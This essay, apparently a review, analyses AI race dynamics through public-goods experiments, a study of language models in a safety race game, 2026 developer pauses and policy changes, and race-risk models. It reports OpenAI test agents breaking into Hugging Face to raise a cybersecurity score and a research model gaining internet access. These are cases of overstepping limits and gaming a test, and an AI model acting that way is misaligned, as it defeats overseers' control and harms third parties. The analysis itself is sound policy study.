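| Free riders | Exact matching, round 5 | Exact matching, round 10 | Matching 90%, round 5 | Matching 90%, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| One | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

One free rider is enough to ruin cooperation among three people who would otherwise match one another's contributions indefinitely. But cooperation also fades without any free riders if everyone tries to give slightly less than the rest. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that this imperfect matching drives the decline. AI races between ordinary firms can likewise go wrong without a reckless developer.

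Giving declines less in real groups than this arithmetic suggests. In the 2021 study, average giving fell only from 4.93 to 3.14 over ten rounds. One reason may be that free riders are less consistent than their tables imply. The free riders in Zurich gave 2 tokens on average when they had to choose a single contribution without knowing what the others would give.

### Do a few free riders drag down the rest?

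In *One bad apple?*, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) identified each person's type in advance and then chose who would play with whom. According to a 2009 draft of the study, 102 people played in groups of three, with zero to three selfish members per group. Each group stayed together for 15 rounds, and half of the groups learned which types they contained.

Groups with more selfish members did worse because the selfish members gave less and led the conditional cooperators to give less too. The second effect grew with the number of selfish members. This is the best evidence here that uncooperative people change the behaviour of others, because the experimenters chose each group's mix of members and did not have to infer it from how people played.

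It is less certain whether people react to knowing that a selfish member is present or only to what that member does. The draft reports that groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators gave significantly more in the first round if they knew the group's mix. Knowing the mix made no significant difference to the other groups. The published version concludes that the results did not depend on whether people knew the mix. If that is right, these players, unlike Hobbes's moderates, waited to see what others did before reacting.

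Contributions fell even in groups without a selfish member. People cut their contributions sharply when the others gave less than expected, but raised them only slightly when the others gave more, so a good round could fail to make up for a disappointing one. A decline is not certain, however, since some other experiments have kept contributions high and fairly steady by grouping cooperators together.

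In *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments*, Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007) sorted people into groups by how much they gave, without telling them, and compared these groups with others whose members changed at random. They theorized that a person's first contribution reveals how cooperative that person is, and that grouping cooperative people together increases giving and sometimes sustains it. They linked the usual decline in giving to selfish players discouraging the conditional cooperators. However, people sorted by behaviour may be hard to classify, because a cooperator who has spent several rounds among free riders looks like one, so de Oliveira and colleagues tested people on a separate day.

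Kerr, Rumble and colleagues, in *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?*, found that the threat of exclusion stopped people from copying a few uncooperative group members, but not from copying an uncooperative majority. The threat may work better in smaller groups. The leading AI developers are a small group, but they have no obvious way to expel a member from the race.

Cooperation can spread too. The review *When cooperation begets cooperation* describes experiments in which some players kept contributing whatever happened, and their presence led others to contribute larger amounts, and more often. None of the race experiments planted a company that always played Safe, so they can't show whether one would have the same effect.

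### Are the types real?

A more basic objection is that many conditional cooperators may be confused. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* discusses two studies in which people played against computers, so that nobody else gained from their generosity. About half still cooperated conditionally, the same share as among people playing with other people. One of the studies found that conditional cooperators were more likely than free riders to have misunderstood the game. If confusion explains their behavior, some of what looks like a taste for fairness is people copying others because they don't know what else to do.

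People's motive for copying others may not matter much to whether free riding spreads, since someone who copies out of confusion will still give less after seeing a free rider. The motive matters more for predicting how a company would behave, because its managers would presumably study the rules for longer than a student in a laboratory would.

Types can also shift with the situation. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* found a larger share of free riders in small groups than in large ones. Outside the laboratory, *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* found that most members had a usual role, such as helping more than they were helped, but many changed roles from one order to the next. It seems safer to treat recklessness as a tendency that circumstances can strengthen than as a permanent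 trait.

The public-goods game is also more forgiving than a race to dangerous AI. If one of four members gives nothing, the group still benefits from what the other three give, whereas caution by most AI developers may not help at all if the least careful one determines the risk for everyone.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, which Fernández Domingos and Han wrote with researchers in Vietnam, tests seven language models in the two-player race, with each model playing 60 times. Five of the seven are small or fast versions, although the full title refers to "Frontier LLMs".

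A model can give a valid answer in every round without keeping track of the race, so the researchers first tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always looked up the right payoff for a round. But it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. In one set of races, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game altered the share of unsafe moves by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but had no effect when Q did.

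This small open model's failures show why similar play is poor evidence of similar reasoning, though they don't show that the seven other models were confused. The human players had to pass a comprehension test before they could start, and 27 of the 471 recruits failed it.

The table compares the seven language models with people. Its last column comes from a statistical model built to predict each move after the first from five facts: the rival's last move, the player's own last move, the player's lead or deficit, the maximum risk and the round number. The column gives the share of the predictive weight that fell on the rival's last move.

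| Player | Unsafe moves, first five rounds | Weight on rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move only weakly predicted its next one. Claude Sonnet 5 was far more cautious than people, yet its moves were about as closely tied to its rival's as people's were. How often a model takes risks is therefore a poor guide to whether a reckless rival would change the model's behaviour.

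The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because the model played Unsafe almost always at a maximum risk of 10 per cent and almost never at 90 per cent. Both companies in a race did this, so the rival's last move mostly reflected which version of the race they were in. This behaviour is closer to the best strategy given the payoffs than anything people did. GPT-5-nano, by contrast, played Unsafe 12 to 15 per cent of the time at every level of risk.

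People also varied more than any single language model. The researchers grouped similar races and found eleven patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. In a threshold model, whether aggression spreads depends on the range of nervous and relaxed players, and a race among copies of one language model may therefore lack that range.

The researchers could make most of the models reckless by adding a short description of the company's executive to the prompt. Five of the seven models played with six such personas, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-loving one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, unsafe play differed by only about five points between those who chose the riskiest gambles and those who chose the safest. The researchers caution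 that a persona is an instruction, not a measured preference, so these figures measure how readily the models obey, not how much risk they would accept by themselves. The figures also measure an agent's response to its own persona, not to a reckless rival's.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano took part in races with three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies increased. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place (33 per cent) than in the lead (20 per cent). With the two most risk-loving personas, it took more risks in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). The researchers suspect that companies that had already played Unsafe often were in the lead for that reason, which also makes the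 human results hard to interpret.

They describe all these findings as exploratory and limited to the models, prompts and settings they tested. Each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. The group-size comparisons also had no lone aggressor among cautious rivals, because every company in a race was a copy of the same model.

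## Whether real AI developers fit the models

Experiments with students and language models give only weak evidence of how companies behave. If the models that include a reckless minority describe the AI industry, developers should differ in how much danger they accept, careful ones should relax their rules when a rival does, and slowdowns should fail as long as one developer refuses to join. The events of 2026 allow a rough check of these predictions, because leading developers paused some of their work, rewrote their safety rules and asked governments to help slow the whole industry.

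### Is any developer the reckless one?

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of rival developer Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

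Although all this makes OpenAI an obvious candidate for the reckless developer, an accident is weak evidence of recklessness, since a company can have one through bad luck or because it tests its systems harder than others do. Amodei thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the break-in as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer and again in September, whereas a dominator would have kept training.

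Real developers may be more like the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, which turn from dominators into moderates as the technology gets more dangerous. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits that pattern at least as well as it fits a permanent label of dominator or moderate.

Other critics think all the leading developers are reckless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he should stop. If these critics are right, there is no cautious majority whose restraint a reckless developer could undo, and models in which ordinary competitors race without any reckless type fit better.

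### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they look for and the protections each one requires. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

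OpenAI attached four conditions to the adjustment. It would have to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the rival's).

The condition about overall risk is easy to meet if, as in Polborn's model, the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone and matching it adds no further risk, but much harder to meet if each developer's product adds its own danger. The promise to stay more protective should keep OpenAI's safeguards stronger than its rival's, but OpenAI did not say by how much. If several developers adopted the same clause, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

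OpenAI may not keep the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, after the break-in and signs that its upcoming Astra system might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

Anthropic has changed its rules more radically. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

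The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

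Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Its plans fall further short of what it recommends for the whole industry when it comes to AI that could replace the company's entire research staff. It recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even a malicious chief executive could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and outside review, but says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

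It does promise to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is almost exactly how a moderate plays the assurance game. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* describes two conditions under which Anthropic would consider delaying its work: a significant lead over its competitors, and strong evidence that all companies developing highly capable AI have robust safety measures. A single company without such measures would keep the second condition from being met.

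Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals did not, "has not yet arisen". So it relaxed its rule before any rival forced it to. Vanderschraaf's moderates switch after they meet an aggressor, but Hobbes's moderates, like those in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, act on what they expect others to do.

Competition may not be the whole explanation. The change coincided with a meeting at which, according to Tech Newsday, the US defence secretary told Amodei to roll back safeguards for military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic also found it difficult to specify years in advance which tests would reveal a danger. And a company that wanted to move faster anyway would have reason to blame its rivals.

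### Calls to slow down, and actual pauses

Around the time of Anthropic's change, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. In July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies made a similar point by signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but does not ask for the slowdown to begin.

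In September Amodei went further and said that developers must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access employees have, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first of these steps.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, and Fudenberg and Koh also name Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had already written that no laboratory had solved its safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. In a passage that Sloan (2026) quotes in *Pacing consensus*, he said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

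A developer that would slow down if its rivals did has the preferences of a moderate, which would make the companies' situation an assurance game rather than the prisoner's dilemma Axios called it. But the developers who say they would slow down may not mean it. Every company gains if its rivals slow down, so a dominator would praise the idea too, just as the most aggressive countries in Baliga and Sjöström's model say "dove".

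Pauses are better evidence because they cost something:

| When in 2026 | Developer | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Paused parts of its frontier training | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
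| November to January | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the summer pause, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers the second pause.

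These pauses contradict the simplest prediction, that nobody holds back while a rival might continue, but they do not show that restraint spreads from one company to another. OpenAI was mostly reacting to trouble with its own systems. Anthropic's delay is more interesting because the company acted without waiting for a law or an agreement, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. But OpenAI had ended its autumn pause a month before Anthropic's delay began, so the two pauses did not test what would happen if both companies stopped together.

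### How much restraint six weeks represents

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead measured Anthropic's six-week delay by how long it postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Most of the six weeks isn't lost because Anthropic has delayed one training run but continues its other research.

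This estimate weakens both sides of the argument. If the delay slows Anthropic by only a few days, it adds little safety but also takes away little of Anthropic's lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the news as a serious competitive loss. Rivals learn less about a company's intentions from a pause that sacrifices little than from one that sacrifices a lot, because a developer that cared mainly about winning could also accept a small sacrifice.

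Anthropic took other steps that may be greater sacrifices. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved over 100 technical employees to safety projects from teams that advance its models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models.

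Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. Even if the most dangerous models were six generations away, the waits would total only 12 weeks. The effect is hard to estimate because a company can continue its research with its previous model while the new one waits. Lifland's group expects the rule to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the most dangerous period. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the group's latest forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days.

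Outsiders may also struggle to tell a real pause from one the developer had already planned. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have used the time to refine them anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes, and Fudenberg and Koh also suggest, could settle questions like this.

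Gan's model gives an idea of what much stronger restraint by one developer could achieve. Three laboratories each put half of their computing power into making AI more capable, and together they run a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one of them cuts back, the results are:

| Share that the restrained laboratory puts into research | Share its two rivals then choose | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same |
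|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, one laboratory almost abandons the race, yet this reduces the risk by only 27 per cent as much as a common rule would. Anthropic's actual restraint is far milder than anything in the table, so it is consistent with a moderate that will make a small sacrifice for safety, or to set a good example, but will not give up the race alone.

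Amodei gives another reason a company might hold back first. In what he calls a "race to the top", good safety practices attract talented staff, so rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, caution can give a company a competitive advantage, which most of the race models leave out. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's importance.

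Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. A developer following this strategy therefore encourages both caution and speed, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### How much speed rivalry adds

Gan also calculates what would happen if laboratories no longer competed for the prize, or no longer disregarded the danger to their rivals. Removing these two reasons to race separately gives the following results. The length of the dangerous period in the third row comes from applying Gan's formula to the research share he reports:

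| | Computing power used for research | Length of dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons to race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for being faster | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule would lower the risk by 69 percentage points. Taking away the reward for speed first lowers it by 63 points, about nine tenths of that total. If the laboratories first learn to count all the danger they create, taking away the reward for speed afterwards lowers the risk by only another 27 points, or 39 per cent of the total. Rivalry and the failure to count all the danger reinforce each other, so neither has a single correct share. Gan's average for rivalry over the two orders is 65 per cent.

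The figures also depend on the race's initial risk. If that risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent, and the neglected harm to others matters more.

Gan assumed that racing laboratories would put half of their computing power into research, then calculated how strong the contest had to be to make them do so. He did not measure its actual strength, so the result is best read as a conditional claim: if laboratories that care about surviving race this hard in so dangerous a situation, ordinary impatience cannot explain it, and something like a prize for speed must. None of the laboratories has to be reckless for this to happen, so an industry could remove its worst member and still go much too fast.

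Gan's model also suggests a remedy. If every laboratory published its capability discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall short of this. Companies would release their findings late or keep some private, and foreign rivals would read whatever came out. A reckless developer could also use everyone else's discoveries while hiding its own.

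### China as the rival that will not stop

Supporters of a fast pace in the United States usually see China as the outlier. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's view: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the same objection to Amodei's proposals.

In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, this view sets trust in China at zero, which makes a race to disaster unavoidable. There is some reason for more trust. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline doesn't show whether either government would stop, but a state determined to race no matter what would have less use for one.

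To find out, Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This is the strategy of a conditional player that opens with a safe move, and it makes sense if that move can be reversed with little loss. How long the United States could wait without falling behind depends on its lead, which Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slower progress, so he believes a domestic slowdown cannot be enough.

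If the United States slows down, it may not lose an equal amount of its lead over China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones and could steal only what already existed. To the extent that this is true, the reckless rival's speed depends on how fast the cautious developers move, and none of the main race models allows for that.

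Export controls on advanced chips are a more direct way to limit an outlier, and they do not require China to trust anyone or fear disaster. A slower rival is less frightening even if it remains just as reckless, so the controls could give American developers more room to be careful. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety, and he has asked for three bills on chips. Mowshowitz supports the bills and agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

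The same controls could make an agreement harder. A country that limits its rival's access to chips and keeps racing looks much like a dominator to that rival. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States had the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The controls would be less threatening if the United States used the time gained to slow down, because China could then see that they were not simply a means of winning.

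Bauschard also questions whether the race is worth running in its present form. He agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country's power also depends on its factories, energy, engineers and alliances, and Bauschard sees no clear path from a slightly better model to military domination. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh everything else, he adds, there would be little reason to assume the country that built it could still control it.

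This argument suggests that a small lead may not be very decisive, but nobody knows how decisive a lead would be once AI can speed up its own development. Amodei believes this has already begun, which would make a lead of a few months more valuable than it used to be. It would also make the race more dangerous, so the same belief gives each side a stronger reason to want a joint slowdown.

### The reckless rival as an excuse

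Any developer can justify its own speed by saying that somebody worse would otherwise win. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives a careful version of this argument to explain Anthropic's position. Suppose a company thinks AI has about an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

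The argument leaves out the chance that the rival would stop too. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 95 per cent if both stop and 60 per cent if only the company does. Stopping is then better than racing if the rival is more than 57 per cent likely to follow. Racing also doesn't guarantee winning. If the company has only an even chance of beating its rival, racing gives a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome, and stopping is better if the rival is more than 29 per cent likely to follow. The case for racing therefore depends on the rival being both less careful and unlikely to stop in response, and evidence that it is less careful doesn't show that it would keep racing.

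Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. Karpf points out that it was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for the race to slow down, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself even if Amodei's concern is sincere. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. Mowshowitz complains instead that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example requires it to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

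Amodei rejects part of this description. He says that leading by example is different from trying to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But one reason he gives against stopping is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an argument about a worse rival.

A company's response to rivals is easier to check than its motives. If a developer races only because of a reckless rival, it should slow down when that rival does and welcome rules that bind both. If it finds a new rival to fear each time the old one slows down, the rival is more likely to be an excuse. OpenAI's autumn pause lasted 11 days, which is too short for a fair test. Anthropic does better on welcoming rules, since it has asked for legislation that would restrict its own work.

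### Rules for every developer

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan explains that the accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

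Gan expects the audits not to slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster. They could lower the risk if they led laboratories to do more safety work, but extra speed would cancel part of that benefit. In the model, raising safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of every laboratory's computing power lets them race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4 per cent.

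OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a limit on progress, a series of thresholds that no developer would cross without showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, but it did not specify the exact thresholds or how to pass them. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. Gan's figures suggest that a full year would be worth having, since the best common rule that delays the end of the dangerous period by no more than 12 months cuts the risk from 75 to 47 per cent.

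Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block a model's release, or its training and internal use, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland expects disputes over which models are that dangerous, but he supports this power because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. His group sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would be closer to Gan's common rule, which fixes the share of computing power that every laboratory puts into research.

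Companies that try to reach an agreement themselves face a legal risk. Gan notes that even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, because the companies that signed it will meet regularly to set safety standards. He thinks there is a case for treating standards on safety and pace differently from agreements on prices or output, though his model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law exists to stop companies from restricting output at their customers' expense, and a joint slowdown could do that. But moderates in an assurance game need to know that the others will hold back too, and a company that fears a lawsuit may avoid the conversations where it could find out.
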